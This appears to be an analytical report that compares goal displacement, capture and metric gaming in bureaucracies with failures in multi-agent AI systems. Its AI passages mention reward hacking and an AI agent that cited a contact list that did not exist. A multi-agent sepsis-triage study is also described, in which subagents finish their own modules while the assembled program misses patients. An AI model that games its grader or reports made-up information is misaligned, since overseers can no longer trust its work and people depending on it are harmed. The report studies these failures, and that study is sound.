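# Goal displacement in bureaucracies as evidence about components capturing AI systems

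## What are goal displacement and capture, and what are AI systems made of?

Goal displacement occurs when people in an organization come to pursue a means, such as a rule or procedure, instead of the purpose it is meant to serve. Sociologists have studied it for most of a century, mainly in bureaucracies. Capture is a related failure in which one part of an organization, or an outside interest, steers the whole organization toward its own objective and away from the organization's purpose. Developers now build AI systems from parts that divide work among themselves, somewhat as offices do, and researchers have begun to look for the same failures in these systems.

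The sociologist Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, illustrated goal displacement with the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. He then travelled to Antarctica on a ship under the American flag, as a member of Byrd's American expedition, to a region that Americans had explored and claimed. The authorities refused him citizenship papers because he had been out of the country. The residence rule presumably exists to pick out people with a real attachment to the United States, and Balchen's part in the expedition seems very strong evidence of such attachment. But to treat the expedition's base as American soil, the officials would have had to rule on an international question outside their authority.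 Merton's reading, that literal adherence to rules had defeated their purpose, therefore fits the outcome, but the case is not evidence of what the officials were thinking.

The AI case comes from a 2026 campaign in which a group of AI agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders. The agents were part of the AI Village, a long-running public experiment that gives AI models their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. They expected people to distrust a fundraiser run by AIs, so they tried to make the campaign checkable. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents put more effort into building and promoting verification protocols than into reaching human donors. By the end they had 29 campaign pages and $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*,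 a machine-written summary. Less capable models had raised $1,984 the year before.

Displacement is probably not the main reason for that drop. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), the organizers' own account, attributes it mostly to lower human interest, because people could no longer join the agents' chat and AI agents had lost some of their novelty. The agents also needed approval for unsolicited outreach, and a bug lost their first requests. But even within these limits, the agents treated proof of honesty as the bottleneck and aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

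### Bureaucracy, displacement and capture

The German sociologist Max Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, described bureaucracy as a modern form of administration in which each office has fixed duties and limited authority to carry them out. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. The staff have expert training, work from written files, and treat the office as their main occupation. They handle cases by general rules, which they can learn. Weber found this pattern in firms, churches and political parties as well as in states. He contrasted it with older forms of rule, in which a king acted through personal trustees and gave each a temporary, loosely defined commission.

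This is a model. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, attributes its later use as a synonym for traditional bureaucracy to Weber's readers. The model is also favourable, and Merton complained that Weber focused almost exclusively on what the structure achieves, namely precision, reliability and efficiency. These gains are real, because a general rule lets a clerk settle thousands of cases without working out each time what the law is for. But the rule works badly for cases that nobody foresaw when drafting it. Merton traced goal displacement to the discipline that bureaucracies instil to make their officials reliable.

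Metric fixation is a related problem in which an organization relies so heavily on a numerical measure that people pursue the measure at the expense of what it stands for. Suppose the naturalization office were judged by the number of files it closed each month. A quick refusal would count as much as a careful grant, and a hard case like Balchen's would hold down the count by taking more time. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, and the office could raise it while serving applicants worse.

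In capture, a part of a system gains influence over the whole, and the system's behaviour moves in that part's direction. Suppose the office's lawyers, who care most about avoiding diplomatic disputes, control which applications reach the people who decide, and the whole department ends up refusing anyone with an unusual travel history. The officials who refused Balchen gained no power by doing so, and displacement in general doesn't require anyone to gain power. Capture can also happen without any confusion of means and ends, because a department can understand the organization's purpose well and still work against it.

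Goal displacement and capture can overlap, however. In sub-goal identification, members of a unit come to see the unit's task as the organization's goal, and the unit will then push its own concern wherever it has leverage. Information is one kind of leverage. Merton, citing President Lowell, describes officials who feel slighted by a newly elected chief and withhold details from him until he makes mistakes, or give him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. This amounts to capture if policy then moves the way the officials want, but the anecdote doesn't show whether it did.

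Influence by itself is not enough for capture either. In the 2025 AI Village, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. The other agents took the list as real, and the group lost more than eight hours to it (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). o3 changed what the whole group did, but through an error that spread, and there is no sign that the error served any objective of o3's.

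### Why delegation creates the problem

Economists call the party that delegates work the principal and the party that does it the agent. A principal delegates because she lacks the time or the knowledge to do everything herself, and for the same reason she cannot check everything the agent does. She relies instead on rules, reports and measures. All of these are incomplete, so the agent can satisfy them without serving her purpose.

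The textbook version of the problem adds a conflict of interest, in which the agent would rather shirk or build an empire. But missing information can cause the problem without such a conflict. A clerk who knows the residence rule but not the reason for it will turn Balchen away in good faith. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar point by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control requires the goals of subsystems to fit both the goals of the whole and one another, even where a single party runs all the subsystems.

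"Agent" has a second meaning in AI. Anthropic's definition, quoted by the programmer Willison, is a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. It calls a program, reads the result, and chooses the next call. Such a system is usually an agent in the economists' sense too, since it works for a user. If it passes part of the work on, it also becomes a principal. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the sources of goals and incentives in firms and AI systems. In a firm, management determines the goals, and incentives depend on contracts and on the balance of risk and reward. In an AI system, the user or provider determines the goals, and incentives depend on a reward function, the rule that assigns scores to behaviour.

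### The parts of an AI system

In this report, a component is any part of an AI system that does some of its work. The central component is the model, whose behaviour comes from training. In one common form of training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests, or another trained model. Some graders score only the final outcome, while others score every step. Xian and colleagues note that scoring every step suits only fields such as coding and mathematics, where the intermediate steps vary less.

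Either way the grader applies a proxy, and the model may learn to score well without doing what the grader is meant to check. Researchers call this reward hacking. A learned module is a part whose behaviour comes from training. The term covers graders, reward models (which predict how good an answer is) and mechanisms inside a network. A more speculative possibility is an inner optimizer, a learned module that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the training objective.

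Developers combine the model with other components. A tool is a program that the model calls to do a specific job, such as searching or running code. A coordinator is a model instance that divides a task and combines the results, and a subagent is an instance that handles one part of the task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes subagents that each have their own instructions and their own context window, which is the text a model can work from at one time. Each subagent returns only a summary to the main conversation, and users can restrict it to certain tools. Anthropic's research product has the same structure, with a lead agent that devises a strategy and launches subagents to search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* also lists a subagent for citations.

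Summaries save space but lose information. Kozobarich describes how agents in the AI Village condense their own memories until only the conclusions remain, without the doubts that accompanied them. A coordinator that reads only summaries of its subagents' work risks missing their doubts in the same way.

### One task from request to result

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built teams simple enough to follow from start to finish. One task was to write a program that reads each intensive-care patient's records and decides whether to discharge the patient or treat them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The two goals in the request were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

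No program can meet both targets, as the researchers intended. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms. The budget covers treating only 14. So the request already omits part of the hospital's purpose. A hospital wants to save its patients and make its money last, but the team receives only two numbers and isn't told which to prioritize when they conflict.

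A project manager, the coordinator in this team, reads the whole request and the existing code, splits the work into eight subtasks, and hands each to one of eight coders. The manager can only read files and run commands, and in the basic version it cannot message the coders directly, so its handoff instructions matter a great deal. In earlier experiments with similar teams, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that constraints missing from a written subtask tended to drop out of the work.

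Each coder builds one module. All eight run on the same model as the manager, so they have the same ability and training. Their contexts differ because each coder can see the files in a shared workspace but not another coder's reasoning or conversation. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the agents are aware of both goals. However, no coder has the job of weighing one against the other. A coder that tests only its own module may never run the assembled program on patient data, which would reveal the missed cases.

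The tools work with even less information. A command line runs the command it receives. The finished program may also call a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to help classify patients, and that model has only the text the program sends it. If a coder's prompt leaves out the consequences of a missed case, the model's answer won't take them into account.

Some versions of the team add reviewers. A coder submits a module, and a reviewer approves it or asks for changes until it passes. Ordinary reviewers check the individual module, but eight correct modules can still make a program that sends sick people home. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried reviewers who were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

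The run ends when no agent has a task or message waiting, or when time runs out, whether or not the program does what a hospital needs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the basic team's programs than for a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group act less on a problem because each leaves it to the others. This is at least close to goal displacement, since finishing the module has taken the place of protecting the patient. It is not capture, because no coder steered the team toward an objective of its own.

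### What the history of organizations could be evidence of

Similarities between an office and an AI team prove little by themselves. Xian and colleagues are sympathetic to the comparison, but they conclude that an AI system cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organization it imitates, partly because language models do not reliably reproduce human behaviour.

The history of bureaucracies can still show that a mechanism exists. One well-documented office where a rule defeated its own purpose proves that this can happen among competent people who mean no harm. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the record surely overstates the frequency of failure, because few people write about offices where nothing went wrong. Tekofsky similarly warns that events in the AI Village show what AI agents can do, but not how often they do it.

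History is more useful when it records the conditions under which a mechanism operated. Merton tied displacement to graded careers, promotion by seniority and pride of craft. A subagent that exists for a single task has no career, so in that respect it is closer to the king's temporary trustee than to Weber's official. If AI teams still show the same outcome, either something else is producing it or Merton's conditions were never necessary. Knowing which is true would change where we expect to find the failure next.

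Whether a remedy works is also evidence about what caused the problem. If an agency's failures continue after it adds inspectors but stop after it gives one person authority over the whole result, the cause was probably divided responsibility more than careless work. An agency can try such changes only once or twice in a generation, while everything else is changing too, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues could run each version of their sepsis team about thirty times.

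## How do rules become ends in themselves?

Merton first answered this question in 1940, in his essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". He argued that a large office handling thousands of cases must be able to rely on its clerks to treat like cases alike, even when nobody is watching, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. Instructions alone won't secure that devotion; officials have to feel that following procedure is right. Merton thought this feeling had to be stronger than the work strictly requires, and he compared the excess to the margin of safety that an engineer adds to a bridge.

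Careers strengthen officials' attachment to rules. An official rises by seniority, earns a little more each year and can look forward to a pension. A serious irregularity could put this at risk, whereas a bad decision that follows the rules usually won't. Colleagues who don't have to compete for promotion also tend to unite in defending their procedures against outsiders. Training has the same effect. Merton borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" for a skill that fails when conditions change. His example was chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food and still come when it is rung to bring them to slaughter.

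The damage begins when officials become attached to the procedure instead of its purpose. A new clerk may apply the residence rule to serve its purpose, and twenty years later apply it simply because it is the rule. The difference shows only when someone like Balchen applies, and by then the clerk may not be used to asking what the rule is for. Merton concluded that the same features that make a bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

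A sceptic could reply that even a sensible rule will produce some bad outcomes. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 990 of 1,000 cases, while clerks who use their own judgment get 970 right. The office that follows the rule wrongs ten people, but relying on the clerks' judgment would wrong thirty. Goal displacement also requires that officials keep applying the rule after it plainly doesn't fit the case, even though they could easily do something about it, such as pass the file to a superior. Merton's essay offers illustrations but no comparison of this kind, so we can't use it to work out how many of the bad outcomes came from displaced goals and how many from sensible rules applied to unusual cases.

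### Two government offices and a gypsum plant

Two of Merton's students observed people at work. One of them, Peter Blau, whom the National Academy of Sciences (2024) counts among the founders of organizational sociology, studied a state employment agency and a federal agency that checked whether businesses obeyed the law, and published the results in 1955 as *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy*.

The federal agency required its agents to take hard questions only to their supervisor. The agents asked one another instead, because asking the supervisor revealed their ignorance to the person who rated them. Blau thought these consultations improved their decisions. Agents were also required to report any businessman who offered them a bribe, but their colleagues strongly disapproved of agents who made such reports.

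These officials broke rules quite freely, and sometimes the work was better for it. Blau also saw officials cling to procedure, but he attributed this more to insecurity than to attachment to the rules. Officials who were unsure of their standing with superiors or colleagues followed the regulations rigidly, while those who felt secure adapted them. (In the employment agency, much of the distortion came from the statistics that supervisors kept on each interviewer, which is a problem of measurement.) Two offices are too few to show that insecurity is the usual cause, but Blau's explanation conflicts with that of Merton, who blamed secure careers for much of the rigidity.

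Alvin Gouldner's study found that rules grew out of distrust. In the late 1940s his team observed a plant that mined gypsum and made wallboard. *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's account of the resulting 1954 book, describes what happened when the plant changed managers. "Old Doug" (the names are fictitious) had been lenient, giving workers a good deal of freedom and forgiveness when they broke rules. Gouldner called this the indulgency pattern. After Doug died, senior management appointed "Vincent Peele" and expected him to raise production. Peele enforced old rules, added new ones and formalized discipline.

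Gouldner's explanation is that Peele, as a newcomer, had none of Doug's friendships in the plant and couldn't count on anyone's goodwill, so he relied on rules. But workers can also learn from a rule the least they can do without getting into trouble, and those who resented Peele could do only that much. A suspicious manager sees minimal effort as proof that the workers need watching. He supervises them more closely, they resent it more, and he writes another rule. The French sociologist Michel Crozier later made vicious circles of this sort central to his account of bureaucracy in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*.

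This process leads to the outcome Merton described, but from nearly the opposite feeling. The workers follow the letter of the rule at the expense of its purpose because they dislike the regime behind it. If Gouldner is right, looking for goal displacement only among loyal officials would miss some of it.

Not every rule at the plant worked this way. Gouldner distinguished three patterns by who supported the rules:

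- In *mock bureaucracy* neither managers nor workers took a rule seriously, usually because someone outside the plant had imposed it. The ban on smoking was one such rule.
- In *representative bureaucracy* both sides thought a rule made sense and expected others to keep it, as they did with safety rules.
- In *punishment-centered bureaucracy* one side forced a rule on the other. The publisher's summary, Simon & Schuster's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, mentions only managers as enforcers here, but Talking About Organizations notes that workers could also impose their will on managers.

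The distrust loop occurs in the punishment-centered pattern. Safety rules were numerous and detailed but didn't set it off, so the number of rules alone can't be the cause. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996), Adler and Borys later drew a similar distinction between enabling rules, which help people do their work, and coercive rules, which are meant to extract effort from them. They used it to reconcile contradictory findings about how written procedures affect employees.

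Gouldner's evidence comes from a single plant, where Peele arrived under pressure to produce more, and that pressure might have soured relations under any manager. But Gouldner could compare the plant's miners with its surface workers. Both groups had the same company and manager, yet the miners resisted the new discipline and it took much less hold among them. A successor's distrust is therefore not enough to produce a rule-bound workplace, because the workers also have to be unable or unwilling to refuse.

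### Does bureaucratic work make people rigid?

Most of the classic evidence comes from Merton's essay, Blau's study of two offices and Gouldner's study of a plant, but none of the three researchers measured whether bureaucratic work changes how people feel about rules. Surveys come closer to testing this, and their results fit poorly with Merton's argument.

In 1971, the sociologist Melvin Kohn published the best-known test of the claim that office discipline makes people rigid. He surveyed about 3,100 employed American men and compared those in bureaucratic organizations with those outside them. The bureaucrats were instead slightly more open to new experience and more flexible in their thinking, and they put more value on directing themselves. Education explained some of the difference, but Kohn attributed more of it to the bureaucrats' better protection against dismissal, somewhat higher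 pay and more complex work.

Racko (2015), in *Values of Bureaucratic Work*, found something similar with newer data. He compared 582 employed senior managers with 93 self-employed ones in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway and France. The questionnaire asked, among other things, how important they found it to do as they were told and follow rules. The employed managers cared less than the self-employed about conformity, security and tradition, and more about novelty and independence. Managers with more years in bureaucratic employment also cared less about conformity and the values grouped with it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Merton's argument.

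Neither survey is decisive. The differences were small in Racko's data and, by his account, smaller still in Kohn's. Both men surveyed people at one point in time, so either result could reflect who joins a bureaucracy rather than what it does to them. Racko thinks this unlikely, because people generally expect bureaucratic work to be dull and wouldn't choose it for its openness. But his argument doesn't address promotion. If organizations pass over their most timid officials, a sample of senior managers will look open-minded even if many of the clerks below them, whom Merton was mostly writing about, are timid.

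A person's general outlook can also differ from how they behave in a particular job. Someone who enjoys new ideas may still reject a form because it was filled in with the wrong colour of ink. So the surveys are evidence against the claim that bureaucracy produces a rigid personality, but they don't show whether it produces rigid decisions.

One part of Merton's argument, that jobs shape people, has better support. Kohn and Schooler's *Job Conditions and Personality* followed workers over time and found that self-directed work made them more flexible in their thinking, while oppressive conditions caused distress. Flexible thinking also led people, over time, into jobs with more responsibility and latitude. The effect of a job seems to depend on how much it lets people decide for themselves, which can vary widely within one bureaucracy.

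Merton expected tenure and pensions to make officials timid, but Blau found timidity among the insecure, and Kohn thought job protection was one reason bureaucrats were more open. If Blau and Kohn are right, officials cling to rules mainly when departing from one could hurt them and they have little room to judge for themselves. This version of the mechanism seems the more plausible one to compare future cases with, although nobody in these studies changed officials' security and measured the effect on their decisions.

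### What if nobody follows the rules?

Another objection is that formal rules often have little effect on how people work. Blau's agents ignored the rule against consulting colleagues, and Gouldner's workers smoked despite the ban. If people routinely disregard the rules, attachment to them can hardly be why the organization fails at its purpose.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why an organization would keep rules that it doesn't follow. Laws, professions and public opinion all carry expectations about what a proper school or hospital looks like. An organization that meets them gains legitimacy and money whether or not the required structures help it do its job. Because the structures are general, they often fit an organization's particular work badly, and sometimes they contradict one another. The organization would disrupt its work if it enforced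 them and lose support if it abandoned them, so it keeps them on paper and lets employees sort out the real work informally. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.

Decoupling can protect a purpose from a bad rule. A teacher who quietly departs from an unsuitable curriculum may serve her pupils better than one who follows it. But decoupling also hides failure. An organization that keeps its formal rules separate from its actual work has reason to avoid inspection, because an inspector would see that the two differ. Meyer and Rowan argue that such organizations make their goals vague and replace results with categories: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." A bus company has to run its required routes whether or not anyone rides.

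That looks a lot like goal displacement, and Meyer and Rowan cite Merton's essay when they describe it. But here the cause is that outsiders reward the organization for being seen to follow the procedure, so nobody has to love it. Meyer and Rowan suggest that, in the extreme case, a large defence contractor can get paid for following agreed procedures even when the product doesn't work.

So the objection limits Merton's argument, but the problem remains. The objection also suggests that this sort of displacement should be worst where outsiders can see whether an organization followed its procedure but can't easily see whether the procedure worked. Customers can inspect a car and refuse to buy it, which keeps a car maker's procedures tied to results. It is much harder to inspect what a high school graduate has learned.

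Meyer and Rowan presented this as a theory, with propositions for others to test and examples to illustrate it. Researchers have since documented decoupling in schools, corporations, government agencies and police forces, so there is little doubt that it exists. The remark about hospitals and schools is dated, though, because both now publish far more data about their results than they did in 1977. Those data can also become targets.

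### Whose goal is it?

All of this assumes that an organization has a goal for the rules to displace. Richard Cyert and James March challenged this in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things, and the firm's goals as the terms of their current bargain. Those terms can contradict one another, and the firm copes partly by attending to different demands at different times. On this view, an observer who complains that a department has lost sight of "the" goal may only be siding with one member of the coalition.

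In 1961, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organization's official goals, which appear in charters and annual reports, from its operative goals, which we can infer from what it does. A hospital may officially exist to heal the sick while its budget and appointments serve the research interests of its senior doctors. If it has always run that way, no goal has been displaced, because healing the sick was never its operative goal.

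We can answer much of this by asking about the purpose of a rule instead of the goals of a whole organization, since rules often have a clearer purpose than organizations do. Whether a residence rule defeated its own purpose in Balchen's case depends on what the rule was for, not on what the whole United States government wanted.

A rule does not always have a single purpose. Suppose some legislators voted to require five years of continuous residence because they wanted committed citizens, and others because they wanted fewer immigrants. Refusing Balchen citizenship defeats the first group's purpose but serves the second's, so no study of the clerk's state of mind would settle whether this is displacement. The best a researcher can do is name the purpose, and whose it is, before looking at the outcome. Perrow's distinction helps because a record of budgets and decisions can show that an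 operative goal changed after a rule came in. Without some such record, an observer can easily call any unwelcome result "goal displacement."

### When the goal has been reached

An organization can also change its goal because it has achieved the old one. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes, collected small gifts from tens of millions of Americans. In 1955 a field trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the foundation had funded, was safe and effective. The foundation had largely accomplished its purpose, and it had 3,100 local chapters.

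Columbia University researcher David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers at about this time. *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, published in e-Volunteerism, asks what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done the job. In his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, Sills described the search for a new purpose as the succession of goals, a term Blau had also used. In succession, unlike in displacement, the old purpose no longer needs serving.

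The foundation's leaders made the change deliberately. Baghdady and Maddock (2008) recount in *Marching to a Different Mission* that planning began well before the vaccine succeeded. The foundation commissioned a Gallup survey of 2,000 people, and Columbia researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. Melvin Glasser, who led the planning, drew up 28 criteria for a new mission and identified 16 neglected health problems. In July 1958 the foundation announced that it would add arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to its work on polio.

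The leaders did not behave like clerks who had forgotten what their rules were for, but the case does not fit the distinction neatly. One essential criterion was that the new problem should threaten people everywhere and of every class, so that it would suit a campaign built on small gifts. The leaders rejected geriatrics partly because they doubted that it would interest the chapters, and they worried that mental illness would give volunteers too little to do. To a considerable extent, then, they looked for a purpose that fit their existing fundraising organization. That may have been sensible, since the organization had just helped to defeat polio.

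The public was slow to follow. Donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years. They began to recover in 1965, when the foundation concentrated on birth defects. Baghdady and Maddock blame much of the decline on a mission that was too broad and abstract, although donors also thought polio was over.

People whom polio had already paralysed still needed care, and the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, had promised to go on paying for it. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. In 1960 O'Connor ended the payments, ordered chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund, and committed the foundation to help build the Salk Institute.

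## What happens when people are judged by a number?

In the state employment agency that Blau studied, supervisors at first judged interviewers by how many interviews they completed. The agency existed to find people jobs, but an interviewer who spent the afternoon telephoning employers for one client looked less productive than a colleague who had interviewed ten. Later the supervisors also counted placements, and some interviewers began to hide notices of job openings from one another. Both counts were proxies for the agency's purpose, and in both cases staff found ways to raise them that did little for the unemployed.

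V. F. Ridgway used the interview count as an example in a 1956 article, "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements". He doubted that adding measures, or combining them into one score, would solve the problem. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called the problem the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but mostly reward research. A professor who neglects her students to write another article knows what a university is for, and she breaks no rule. In this respect metric fixation differs from the attachment to rules that Merton described. Because a number, unlike a rule, doesn't prescribe an action, people who want to raise it will look for the easiest way.

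Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that this happens because people change their conduct when they know that others will use the data to control them. Soon after Goodhart, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the stronger claim that relying on an indicator for decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. It is as if an employee who warmed the office thermometer with his hand often made the room colder as well as spoiling the reading.

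### A worker with two tasks

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered a way to calculate when a reward would help and when it would do harm, which none of these writers had done. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing.

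In earlier models the worker usually had one task, and the main argument against a large bonus was risk. Measured performance depends partly on luck, and most people dislike pay that varies with luck. The best bonus for each unit of measured effort was then

b = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

Here B′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measure, and C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. When the measure is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and the worker should receive the full value of her extra effort.

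This conclusion can fail badly when there are two tasks. Suppose a worker divides her time between a task that her employer can measure and one that he can't. The tasks are equally tiring, so only her total hours, t, matter to her, and her disutility is (t − 10)²/4. She would rather work ten hours than sit idle, but beyond ten she dislikes each hour more than the last. Her output is the square root of the product of her measured and unmeasured hours, so it is zero if she entirely neglects either task.

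On a fixed wage she works ten hours. She doesn't mind how she splits them, so she is willing to do five hours of each, as the employer prefers. Her output is √(5 × 5) = 5.

Now the employer adds a bonus of 1 for every measured hour. She works until the burden of a little more time, (t − 10)/2 per hour, equals the bonus, at twelve hours. An unmeasured hour is just as tiring and earns no bonus, so she spends all twelve on the measured task. The employer records an improvement from 5 hours to 12 and owes her 12 in bonuses, but her output is √(12 × 0) = 0.

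A smaller bonus doesn't help. At 0.1 per hour she would work 10.2 hours and still spend all of them on the measured task, because she is otherwise indifferent between the tasks and any bonus makes her prefer the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in every case of this kind, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The measure in the example records her hours perfectly, so the problem isn't caused by measurement error.

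The collapse does depend on strong assumptions. If output were simply the sum of the hours, the same bonus would raise it from 10 to 12. And a real teacher usually cares whether her pupils can write, so she would give up some of that work for a bonus but probably not all of it. For cases where the worker still does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula, in which the best bonus depends on

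B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. So the employer should reward the measured task only if the gain there is worth more than the work it displaces. The ratio can also be negative, when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, a bonus for basic skills improves both, and the case for it is stronger than if the tasks were unrelated.

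In the fast-food industry, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee has reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value because he owns it, whereas a manager on a sales bonus might let it run down. Their model can explain this pattern, but the pattern doesn't test the model. They also suggest that bureaucracies have rigid rules because their work is hard to measure. An employer who can't safely reward the right activity can at least forbid the distracting ones. On this view, an office that replaces its rules with targets may stop staff from following rules for their own sake, as Merton described, only to start rewarding the wrong behavior, as Kerr described.

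The model relies on only one human trait, the worker's response to the bonus, so the same arithmetic could apply to reward hacking in AI systems.

### Shifting effort, choosing cases and changing the record

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker can only move hours from one task to another, but real staff can also falsify the score or choose cases that will score well. These responses do different kinds of harm, and researchers need different evidence to detect them.

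The English National Health Service (NHS) provides examples of all of them. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organization an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

One of the targets limited how long new patients could wait for an outpatient appointment. Bevan and Hood describe a major hospital that met it in ophthalmology by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. Over two years 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. This is much like the case of the worker with two tasks, because new and returning patients needed the same doctors' time, but the hospital measured only how long the new ones waited.

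Other hospitals timed their extra effort to coincide with the measurement. The British Medical Association surveyed emergency departments and reported that many brought in extra staff, or cancelled planned operations, while the government was measuring their waiting times. If a hospital had employed the extra staff all year round, it would have been doing what the policy was meant to achieve.

Choosing cases was a particular worry in the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme, which Barnow and Smith describe as the main federal training programme for disadvantaged Americans from 1982 to 1998. The programme was meant to raise what people could earn, but measuring that improvement would have cost too much, so the government measured trainees' jobs and wages when they left or about three months later. A centre could therefore score well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway,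 a practice known as cream-skimming. Courty, Kim and Marschke, in *Curbing Creamskimming*, found that when the system made it more rewarding to enrol clients from particular groups, caseworkers took more people from those groups, including some who were likely to do less well. But a caseworker could still pick the most promising members of each group.

Centres could also choose when a case counted. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) explains that the measures were averages over the people who had officially left during the year. Suppose a centre needs 65% of its leavers to have jobs to get an award. By June, 90 people have left and 60 of them are working, which is 67%. Ten more have finished their courses without finding work. If the centre records their departure now, its rate drops to 60% and it misses the award. If it keeps them enrolled until July, it gets the award,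 and the ten count in next year's rate instead.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) examined whether strategic reporting took time and other resources away from productive work or changed only the accounts. They found that it harmed the programme's true goal. In *A General Test of Gaming*, they tested something closer to Goodhart's claim by comparing how well a measure tracked the programme's goal before and after the measure began to affect awards. The correlation fell, as they had predicted.

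The evidence of selection in surgery is weaker. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal reports that after hospitals published death rates, surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Only about 2% of patients die, so one extra death can greatly raise a surgeon's death rate for the year.

The best study of falsification is *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003), which looked for Chicago teachers or administrators who had cheated on pupils' multiple-choice tests, most simply by changing the answers. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that Chicago pupils in the third to seventh grades gave between 1993 and 2000. If a teacher cheats, the class's scores should rise unusually sharply that year and then rise little or fall the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. The answer sheets may also contain suspicious patterns, such as pupils giving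 identical blocks of answers, or missing easy questions and getting hard ones right. In most classes these two signs were nearly unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with strange score changes rose sharply, and Jacob and Levitt used the excess to estimate cheating.

They estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year, depending on where they set the cutoffs. The true figure is probably higher, because when they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class themselves, their method caught the change less than 60% of the time. But it wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes that had improved by the same amount through good teaching.

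In 2002 the Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method of detecting cheating by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The average Chicago class had gained 14.3 points in reading over the year. The classes they had identified as most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points, but lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Classes with large gains and normal answer sheets had gained 20.6 points and did slightly better on the retest. The ordinary test results alone would have made both groups of teachers look excellent.

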